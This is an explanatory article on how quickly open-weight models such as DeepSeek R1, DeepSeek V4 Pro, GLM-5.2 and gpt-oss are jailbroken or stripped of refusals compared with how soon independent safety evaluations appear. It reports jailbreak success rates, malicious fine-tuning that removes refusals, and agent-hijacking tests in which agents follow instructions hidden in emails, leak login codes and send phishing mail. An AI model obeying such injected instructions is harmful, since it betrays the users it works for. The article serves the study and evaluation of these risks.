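# The gap between open-weight release and independent safety evaluation

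## Open weights, independent testing and how the gap is measured

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Once a developer publishes the weights, some outsiders try to bypass or remove the model's refusals, while others test how dangerous the model is and publish their findings. The gap between open-weight release and independent safety evaluation is the number of days by which the first public attack on a model precedes the first published independent test.

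A model's weights are numbers, billions of them in a large language model. Training adjusts them gradually until the model's output looks like what the developer wants, and running the model means doing arithmetic with them on whatever the user has typed. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can therefore run the model. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries, describes a range of access. At the closed end, a company keeps a model entirely to itself. Further along, people can use it through an app or a programming interface, and some developers let customers retrain it a little that way. In all these cases the weights stay on machines that the developer controls, whereas the developer of an open-weight model releases them for others to download. Most open-weight models are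 not open source, because the developer keeps the training data and code private and may attach licence conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models.

There are good reasons to publish weights. Bengio and colleagues mention the benefits to researchers who could never afford to train such a model, speakers of languages that big companies neglect, and users who would rather not send sensitive data to someone else's server. Publishing weights also helps safety research, since outsiders can study the model without the developer's permission.

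### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. People were downloading it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to reverse the release.

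Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub can delete a model's page. Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual misusers, but it doesn't remove copies that people have saved or posted elsewhere. Those copies also make flaws harder to fix. A fix to a hosted model reaches every user, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Someone who benefits from the flaw has no reason to. Companies that have built the model into their products also inherit its flaws until they replace it.

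### Which safeguards come with the download

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers can train the model to refuse, which makes the refusals part of the weights. The company that hosts the model can also add safeguards around it, such as filters that screen what users type and what the model answers, or staff who look for abuse and close accounts. CAISI, the US government's model evaluator, calls trained-in refusals "model-level safeguards" and the software around a model "system-level safeguards" in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

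Downloading a model's weights provides only the safeguards trained into them. Casper and colleagues consider it valuable for developers to publish their filters as well, but anyone running the model can trivially switch them off. Developers usually protect hosted models with several imperfect safeguards, so that one catches what another misses, but open-weight models lose much of this protection. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, sort these safeguards into training, deployment and monitoring after deployment. When someone runs a model on their own computer, the safeguards that remain are mostly those from training.

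That layer is weak on its own. People can alter the weights to remove the refusal behaviour, and Casper and colleagues argue that enough retraining on enough data will remove it from any model. Developers can only hope to make this laborious. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse, without changing the weights. Jailbreaks also work on hosted models, though a host can at least notice and respond. According to the 2025 report by Bengio and colleagues, attackers using inputs designed to circumvent safeguards succeed about half the time when they get ten tries.

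Developers have one sturdier option, which is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. According to Bengio and colleagues, this can resist harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Casper and colleagues are more cautious in their reading of the research, concluding that the method seems durable when developers filter out a whole field of science or engineering, but much less so for niche topics or simple tendencies such as toxic language.

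### Who tests, and what they test for

An independent evaluation is a published test of a model by a body that neither built it nor answers to its developer. Governments do some of this testing. The American evaluator is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and, by NIST's account, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. An executive order of 29 September 2026 replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST's page for the evaluator is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and the new abbreviation also appears in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice of 24 November. The evaluations of the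 open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were published under the name CAISI.

Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which dates from 2023, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The two bodies sometimes work together. For example, they assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and UK AISI published the assessment.

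Plenty of testing happens outside government. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The security firms Semgrep and Graphistry also tested it. Academics often supply the tests. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, for instance, built ExploitBench, which CAISI uses to measure how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks.

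An evaluator that is independent of the developer can still have a stake in the results. NIST tasks the American centre with assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards, which is relevant to interpreting its evaluations of Chinese models.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous tasks, while a safeguard evaluation tests how well its refusals hold up when people try to defeat them. CAISI did both in its work on GLM-5.2. For the capability tests, it used versions of the leading closed American models with their system-level safeguards turned off, so that refusals would not hide ability. For the safeguard tests, it turned them back on, because the public uses those models with safeguards in place. It tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with no added filters, as the model would run on a downloader's own machine.

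A good capability score is therefore very weak evidence about safeguards. Two models can be equally able to write an attack but differ completely in how often they agree to do it. For open-weight models, capability arguably matters more than safeguards, because a copy stripped of its safeguards will do whatever the model is able to do. CAISI tested no stripped versions, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Refusals still matter because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove them.

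When evaluators can start testing a model depends on how they get access to it. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. Evaluators who wait for the public weights can start no sooner than people who want to remove the model's safeguards. To start earlier, they need early access from the developer or a hosted version released before the weights.

### The gap as a subtraction

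Four dates are enough to measure all this. Let W be the weights release, the day anyone can first download the weights. Let A be the day of the first public jailbreak or stripped copy, M the day of the first documented harmful use, and E the day on which someone publishes the first independent evaluation. Counting in days:

- attack lag = A − W
- misuse lag = M − W
- evaluation lag = E − W
- gap = evaluation lag − attack lag

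A positive gap means that attackers came first. The evaluation lag can be negative, because a developer may let people use a model through its own app or API before publishing the weights. The hosted release is the first day of such use, and the hold is the time from then until the weights release. In August 2026 Z.ai announced a two-week hold for GLM-5.3 to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Casper and colleagues call this general approach staged deployment and value it because it lets a developer watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.

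An invented example shows how to calculate the gap. A company opens a model to users of its app on 1 March and releases the weights 14 days later. Before the weights are released, a government institute tests the hosted version and publishes a capability evaluation. Three days after the release, somebody posts a copy of the model with its safeguards removed. A non-profit publishes a safeguard evaluation in mid-April.

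| Event | Date | Days from hosted release | Days from weights release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted release | 1 March | 0 | −14 |
| Capability evaluation | 10 March | 9 | −5 |
| Weights release | 15 March | 14 | 0 |
| Stripped copy | 18 March | 17 | 3 |
| Safeguard evaluation | 14 April | 44 | 30 |

For the same model and attackers, the gap can be negative or positive depending on which evaluation counts. Measured from the day the weights were released, the attack lag is 3 days. If the capability evaluation counts, the evaluation lag is −5 days and the gap is −5 − 3 = −8 days, so the evaluation came before the attack. If only a safeguard evaluation counts, the evaluation lag is 30 days and the gap is 30 − 3 = 27 days, so the attack came first.

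Moving day zero to the hosted release adds 14 days to every lag but does not change the gap, because W drops out of the subtraction and leaves gap = E − A. The gaps are still 9 − 17 = −8 and 44 − 17 = 27. The gap is wrong if the evaluation and the attack are counted from different days. Counting the capability evaluation from the hosted release and the stripped copy from the weights release gives 9 − 3 = 6, which wrongly puts the stripped copy first. The error is always as long as the hold. This mistake is easy to make because "release" can mean either day. NIST, for example, says that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and then mentions the release of its weights separately.

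The choice of day zero also affects which attacks are counted. Suppose someone had posted a jailbreak of the hosted version on 3 March. An analyst who uses the hosted release as day zero would count that as the first attack, so the gap would be 7 days for the capability evaluation and 42 days for the safeguard evaluation. An analyst who counts only attacks on the downloadable file would exclude it, and the gaps would remain −8 and 27 days.

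### Where the dates mislead

Real dates are less certain, especially for misuse. A host can log requests and spot abuse as it happens, but nobody can do that for weights on private machines. Misuse is therefore recorded only when a researcher or investigator happens to find it, perhaps long after it began, so the recorded misuse lag is an upper bound on the true lag. A model with no recorded misuse may simply not have been investigated. Attack lags have the same problem to a lesser degree, since someone can remove a model's safeguards without telling anyone.

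Evaluators know their results before they publish them. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July and published the results on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The evaluation lag is therefore 31 days if measured to publication and 22 if measured to completion. The completion date is slightly uncertain. The full assessment is dated 8 July but quotes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was evidently still editing it on the day it was published. Publication seems the better date to use, because downstream users and companies can't act on results they haven't seen, though a government might act on them earlier.

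These two errors bias the measured gap in opposite directions. It is too short if the first attack happened before anyone noticed it, and too long for anyone who learned from an evaluation before it was published. There is no good way to work out how far the errors cancel.

Jailbreaks raise a different difficulty because they can be older than the model. It seems safer to date an attack from the day someone shows that it works on the new model, even though that may be an evaluator weeks after release. One could argue that the attack lag is zero whenever an old jailbreak works on a new model, but old jailbreaks don't always work. CAISI tried 30 jailbreaks that were already public, picking the most effective one for each model, and found that on GLM-5.2 the jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed.

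An evaluation done during the hold may also test a different system from the one people later download. The hosted version runs behind the host's filters, and the developer may retrain the model before publishing the weights. A negative evaluation lag is less informative if the model changed between the evaluation and the release.

Finally, the first evaluation to appear may be a narrow one. By 29 June, 13 days after the weights release, eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) had reported results from Semgrep and Graphistry. If those count, the evaluation lag for GLM-5.2 falls from 31 days to 13 at most. But the two firms measured how well the model finds software flaws and investigates security incidents, so the 13-day figure is not the lag for an evaluation of how well it refuses harmful requests.

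## DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The choice of evaluation matters just as much for two models from DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, China. CAISI published results for DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, after 253 days, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, after only 7 days. But the R1 evaluation covered safeguards, while the V4 Pro evaluation included no results on them.

### Jailbreaks of R1 within a week

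R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) made it available on its website and API on 20 January 2025 and published the weights the same day, so it did not hold the weights back. It also released six smaller "distilled" models that it had trained to imitate R1.

People began posting jailbreaks of R1 almost at once, though the exact day is unclear. Laptop Mag's *DeepSeek jailbreakers are tricking the chatbot into bad-mouthing the Chinese government*, published in late January, describes a jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator who had been posting successes "over the past week". One of the posts it reproduces is from 20 January, but that post mentions the "last R1 release" and so seems to be about an earlier version. Some of the jailbreaks only got R1 to criticise the Chinese government. R1 normally avoids the subject, so these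 are jailbreaks by the usual definition, but they are not evidence of danger. The reporter tried another jailbreak and got what looked like a recipe for an illegal drug, which is more worrying.

The first report with a firm date is *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025), from the cyber-intelligence company KELA. It is dated 27 January, so the attack lag is at most 7 days. KELA got R1 to write malware for stealing credit card data and to give instructions for making explosives and toxins. Some of its jailbreaks had been used in early 2023 on GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. The original wording of one still worked on R1, although OpenAI had patched that jailbreak in GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

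KELA sells a product for testing AI systems, and its report gives examples rather than success rates. KELA also found that R1 would produce a table of OpenAI employees' private details, but the details were apparently made up.

Within days, researchers published success rates for attacks on R1. Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) covers two reports. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published one on 30 January. The security firm Enkrypt AI published the other on 31 January, after getting harmful content from R1 in 45% of its tests. The networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania also published a test on 31 January, according to Fortune (2025). They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests, and ran a program that searched for a jailbreak for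 each one. The program succeeded on all 50, and the test cost less than $50.

Given 50 successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate is probably above 94%, at least for requests like those in HarmBench and an attacker with the same program. If the true rate were 94%, a run of 50 successes would happen only about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). Some requests could still fail.

How unusual this made R1 depends on which models it is compared with. Fortune gives a success rate of 26% for o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model. But readers of the Cisco post commented that Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4o had not done much better than R1 in Cisco's chart. Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have weakened the model's safeguards. Its test can't show this, because it didn't compare versions of R1 trained in different ways. One reader suggested that DeepSeek may have put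 little effort into safeguards.

On 3 February, 14 days after the release, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published *Illusory Safety*, a test of what happens when attackers change a model's weights. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) retrained four models to comply with harmful requests. One was the largest distilled R1 model, with 70 billion parameters, and the others were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that customers could retrain through the companies' own services. Before retraining, the models refused almost all harmful requests, and none scored above 6% for harmfulness. Afterwards, all four scored over 80%.

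FAR.AI did not retrain the full 671-billion-parameter R1, but it tried about a dozen jailbreaks on the model and found it somewhat less robust than the others. The retraining result for R1 is therefore inferred from a smaller distilled model. The inference is fairly safe because the same approach worked on models from four companies. Murphy and colleagues also made a version of the distilled model that refused only 1.7% of requests, but it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse, so a low refusal rate can exaggerate how dangerous a retrained model is.

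The first of these outside tests to focus on dangerous abilities, METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), came later, on 5 March, 44 days after R1's release. METR, a research organisation that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, tested a copy of R1 on another company's servers, without help from DeepSeek. It put R1 roughly level with the best models of September 2024 and found no significant evidence of autonomous abilities beyond those of existing models.

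### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

CAISI published its evaluation on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of three DeepSeek models: R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. Promptfoo's *DeepSeek R1 (May 28th Update) Security Report* (2025) gives 28 May as the release date of R1-0528. For V3.1, the security firm SPLX links to a DeepSeek notice with the number 250821, which indicates 21 August. CAISI's evaluation lags are therefore:

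| Model | Weights release | Evaluation lag |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 253 days |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 125 days |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 40 days |

The lags shrink only because CAISI published everything on one day, so they are not evidence that it was getting faster. Other evaluators had published sooner. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists a 27 June report on DeepSeek and Qwen models, 30 days after R1-0528 came out. METR compared the "mid-2025" DeepSeek models, which presumably include R1-0528, to the best models of late 2024.

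CAISI compared the DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it built with universities and other federal agencies. According to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results.

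NIST calls R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. Under a common jailbreaking technique, it answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, and it has to read material written by strangers. In agent hijacking, as CAISI defines it, an attacker hides instructions in that material, hoping that the agent will follow them instead of doing its job. For example, an agent asked to summarise a user's inbox might find an email containing an instruction to forward the user's passwords. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those running on the leading American models.

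The tests took place in a simulated environment, but the agents' actions would have been serious in a real one. DeepSeek agents leaked two-factor login codes in 37% of attempts, compared with 4% for the American models, according to Ticong. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that agents running on V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts, while the leading American model never did.

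CAISI was not a neutral party. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The report also compared R1, released in January 2025, with GPT-5, released that August. The direction of the jailbreak result is still hard to doubt, because Cisco, KELA and FAR.AI had all found R1 easy to jailbreak by early February 2025.

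For the same reason, the jailbreak result added fairly little to what the public already knew. The hijacking result added more because, although Enkrypt AI had called R1 "highly susceptible" to similar manipulation in January, CAISI measured what agents did when manipulated and compared the results with those of other models. By then many people were already using the models. According to NIST, downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

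### V4 Pro and its seven-day evaluation

DeepSeek (2026) released a preview of V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, again making the model available through its website, API and downloadable weights on the same day. The weights were 865 gigabytes, and Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, thought it was the largest open-weight model yet. DeepSeek advertised performance "rivaling the world's top closed-source models". According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash*, the company said elsewhere that V4 Pro was "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best closed models.

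An outside test of V4 Pro's hacking ability appeared four days later. *deepseek v4 thinks different* tested models by having them attack a series of practice systems, including a shop, a bank and a camera. V4 Pro and GLM 5.1, another Chinese model, together matched Anthropic's Opus 4.7 when the better of their two results on each system was counted. This gave the pair twice as many attempts as Opus 4.7, but a full run of V4 Pro cost $3.57, against $129.24 for Opus 4.7. An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro about 36 times for the price of one Opus run.

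CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of V4 Pro on 1 May, seven days after the model's release. It ran the model on its own cloud servers and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out mistakes in its set-up. It then used nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the best American models.

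### How CAISI turns test scores into months

The eight-month figure comes from a method inspired by item response theory, which researchers developed for exams. Given a record of which students answered which questions, the theory estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

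p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model's ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, its probability of success is σ(0) = 0.5. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a given gain in ability always multiplies the odds by the same factor.

CAISI fit abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It reports ability on a scale where every extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. One point therefore equals ln 3 / 200, or about 0.0055, units of θ. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260.

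Take an invented task with a difficulty of 800 points. V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving it. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above the task, so θ − δ is 460 × 0.0055 ≈ 2.53. Its odds are e^2.53 ≈ 12.5 to 1, and its probability of success is 12.5 / 13.5 ≈ 93%. The same calculation for an easier task and a harder one gives:

| Task difficulty | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 90% | 96% | 99% |
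| 800 points | 50% | 75% | 93% |
| 1,200 points | 10% | 25% | 58% |

GPT-5.5's odds of success are 12.5 times V4 Pro's on every task, but the gap in their success rates is only 9 percentage points on the easy task, compared with 43 and 48 on the other two. Easy benchmarks therefore make models look closer than they are. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics test and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

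CAISI converted the gap from points to months by plotting each model's ability against its release date and fitting trend lines to the leading American and Chinese models. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

The benchmarks DeepSeek chose made the model look better. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, claims that the model matches the best closed models on many measures. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's data made V4 Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI's evaluation is more convincing, despite its stake in the result, because it committed to its benchmarks beforehand and two of the nine were not public. The two also disagree less than it seems, since DeepSeek itself admitted to a lag of three to six months.

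But a single score for ability obscures large differences between domains. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but did much worse on CAISI's hacking challenges, solving 32% to Opus's 46%. CAISI estimated the 32% from only part of the benchmark. The five domains have equal weight, so hacking counts for just a fifth of the overall score, even though it matters far more than mathematics for misuse. UK AISI later found that V4 Pro got less far in a simulated network attack than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The lag in hacking may therefore well be longer than eight months.

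### The safeguard test ten days later

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro contained no results on jailbreaks or agent hijacking. FAR.AI published a test of the model's safeguards, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), on 11 May, 17 days after release. V4 Pro refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

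They then tried three jailbreaks, which succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. The first took about 15 minutes and worked every time. The second took 45 minutes and the third 150, and each worked on 99.6% of requests overall. V4 Pro kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken, so its answers were substantive. Struppek and colleagues describe these as attacks for people with little skill, but they measured the times with professional researchers. A beginner might need much longer for the second and third attacks, which the researchers had to develop.

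Someone wrote the first jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and shared it on social media. FAR.AI used it unchanged. V3.2 came out in December 2025, so the jailbreak was probably public four or five months before V4 Pro was released.

Companies that host models usually try to stop this. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a later FAR.AI study of closed models, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected companies to have patched the exact wording. Some closed models were still vulnerable. With the study's automated search, finding a jailbreak that worked across a whole field of dangerous requests cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

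FAR.AI's researchers attacked V4 Pro through DeepSeek's API, and their test shows that DeepSeek had not blocked the old jailbreak on its own service, though it could have. In August 2026 DeepSeek released an updated V4 Pro, first through its API and soon afterwards as weights (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*). Even if the update fixed the flaw, the April weights still have it.

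### The attack lag of an old jailbreak

V4 Pro's attack lag is 17 days if counted to FAR.AI's demonstration of the inherited jailbreak, provided nobody posted a jailbreak of V4 Pro earlier. It is 0 days if counted to the first day someone could have used that jailbreak.

| Evaluation of V4 Pro | Evaluation lag | Gap if attack lag is 17 | Gap if attack lag is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, capability | 7 days | −10 days | 7 days |
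| Struppek and colleagues, safeguards | 17 days | 0 days | 17 days |

Anyone who knew the V3.2 jailbreak could have used it on V4 Pro as soon as they had access, so CAISI's ten-day lead over the attackers, based on the demonstration date, is misleading. The gap for FAR.AI's test is zero by construction, because the same publication counts as both the first attack and the first safeguard evaluation. KELA's report on R1 has a similar double role.

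The choice of attack lag hardly changes CAISI's gap for R1, which is 246 days with a lag of 7 days and 253 with a lag of 0. It matters for V4 Pro because its evaluation was so quick. A range of 0 to 17 days would be a more honest estimate of V4 Pro's attack lag, and the lower end is probably more accurate for anyone who wanted to misuse the model.

Trying the best-known public jailbreaks on every new model on its release day would remove much of this uncertainty. For V4 Pro this would have taken about 15 minutes, and DeepSeek could have done it before the release. Failing such a test is very informative, and both R1 and V4 Pro failed. A pass would prove little, since attackers also look for weaknesses specific to a new model. CAISI makes this point about agent hijacking and recommends attacks tailored to each system.

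### What a capability test leaves out

CAISI's May evaluation found that V4 Pro could solve about a third of some difficult hacking challenges, but it did not show that a jailbreak from social media was enough to make the model help with an attack. The evaluation also provided little information about weapons, because its science benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, whereas FAR.AI asked the model directly for help with weapons.

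Murphy and colleagues argued after their R1 experiments that risk assessments should assume a model will help with any request to the best of its ability. On that view, CAISI was right to quickly publish what it had. But the argument is weaker for people who can paste text into a chat window but could not retrain a model with 1.6 trillion parameters or afford the hardware to do so.

The argument also doesn't apply to agent hijacking, where the victim is the person using the model. A company that builds an email assistant on V4 Pro doesn't want to remove the model's safeguards, but it needs to know whether a stranger's email can take over the assistant. Capability scores don't measure this. CAISI had found this weakness in DeepSeek's earlier models and tested for it again in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, but its V4 Pro evaluation provided no information about it.

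## OpenAI's gpt-oss and testing the worst case before release

Murphy and colleagues wanted risk assessments to assume that a model will help with any request. OpenAI did much the same in the summer of 2025, before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. The company built the most dangerous version of the model it could and used that version's scores to help decide whether to publish the weights.

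### A release postponed by three weeks

OpenAI planned to publish the weights in the week of 14 July 2025. A few days before, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests and gave no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI had already announced a delay in June, as Phillips notes in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes Altman's explanation that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out.

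OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, about three weeks late. It published a paper on the worst-case risks the same day. The public could not use the models through an app or API during the delay, so it was not a hold. It is unclear how much of the testing took place during that time.

### Malicious fine-tuning

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) uses "malicious fine-tuning", which means training a model further to find the most dangerous version an attacker could make from it. Developers of earlier open-weight models had instead reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That rate is a poor measure of the harm a model could do once attackers have retrained it.

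Testing the worst case before release makes the attack lag matter less. If the most dangerous version is safe enough to publish, it makes little difference whether the first jailbreak takes an hour or a month. A long lag only postpones the harm from a version that is too dangerous.

The result depends on how capable an attacker the developer assumes. Wallace and colleagues assumed one with technical expertise, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but unable to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The last assumption is slightly odd, because the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, puts the computing cost of training gpt-oss-120b at $4.2 million to $8.4 million, which such an attacker might be able to afford. The attacker would still lack OpenAI's data and know-how. But the test used OpenAI's own training methods, which makes it harsher than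 most real attacks would be.

The researchers first retrained gpt-oss-120b until it refused almost no unsafe requests, with little loss of general ability. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology training used expert data and included practice in searching the web and in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill in which the model was furthest behind human experts. The hacking training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a system or program to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions.

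They did not do the same for AI self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous there and that a little more training would not change this.

### How dangerous the retrained model was

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below the "High" capability threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

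PaperNotes' summary of the study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, lists the percentage scores from the study's main biology chart. OpenAI's o3 also had its refusals removed and a web browser added. The expert scores, which come from OpenAI, mark the 80th percentile of the experts tested, except on the long-form questions, where the figure is approximate.

| Biology test | gpt-oss-120b before retraining | gpt-oss-120b retrained | o3 | Best other open-weight model | Experts |
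|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (know-how that is rarely written down) | 68.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 63 |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | 0.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | 20 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab procedures) | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 36.4 |

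The retrained gpt-oss scored only 1.2 points below o3 on the tacit knowledge test. The text of the study, however, puts gpt-oss one point ahead, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts o3 first. The order hardly matters, because some of the tests have margins of error of several points. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the 1.2-point difference in arguing that open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. The gap was clearer on the two tests of laboratory procedures, where o3 led by 11 and 6.5 points and both models did worse than the experts.

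Refusals can make test scores misleading. On the long-form test, gpt-oss scored zero before retraining because it refused to answer, and 71.5% afterwards. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. With only those two changes, the model scored within 5 points of the fully retrained version on all four tests. An attacker with far less than a seven-figure budget could therefore probably achieve most of this improvement, as long as removing the refusals did not damage the model.

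Extra training helped less with hacking. The retrained model came within 3 percentage points of o3 on professional-level challenges, where success meant solving a challenge at least once in 12 tries. On five simulated computer networks, neither model could complete an attack without hints. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. It mostly failed because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many failures could expose someone attacking a live system, but not someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer. Lesser harms were still possible, and security researchers later found malware that used gpt-oss.

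OpenAI argued for releasing the model on the grounds that even the retrained version was below High and did not significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. The second claim became easier to defend during testing. OpenAI had at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, but then Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out. Their release cut the retrained model's lead over the best rival on tacit knowledge from 7 points to about 1, although gpt-oss itself was no less dangerous than before.

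Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models or give them browsers, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. But test scores don't measure how easy a model is to run. The larger gpt-oss fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip, while Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters. The blogger thezvi raised this point, and also thought one of the biology charts showed "a potentially substantial jump".

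### What outside reviewers saw

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method before the release: METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, who researches how AI agents exploit software flaws. They received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers.

METR saw early results and transcripts from o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had retrained in the same way as gpt-oss, but did not test gpt-oss itself. METR (2025) calls the scope of its review "intentionally narrow". OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether to release the weights. SecureBio tested the retrained gpt-oss and found it generally better than R1-0528, which had not been retrained, but less reliable and thorough than o3.

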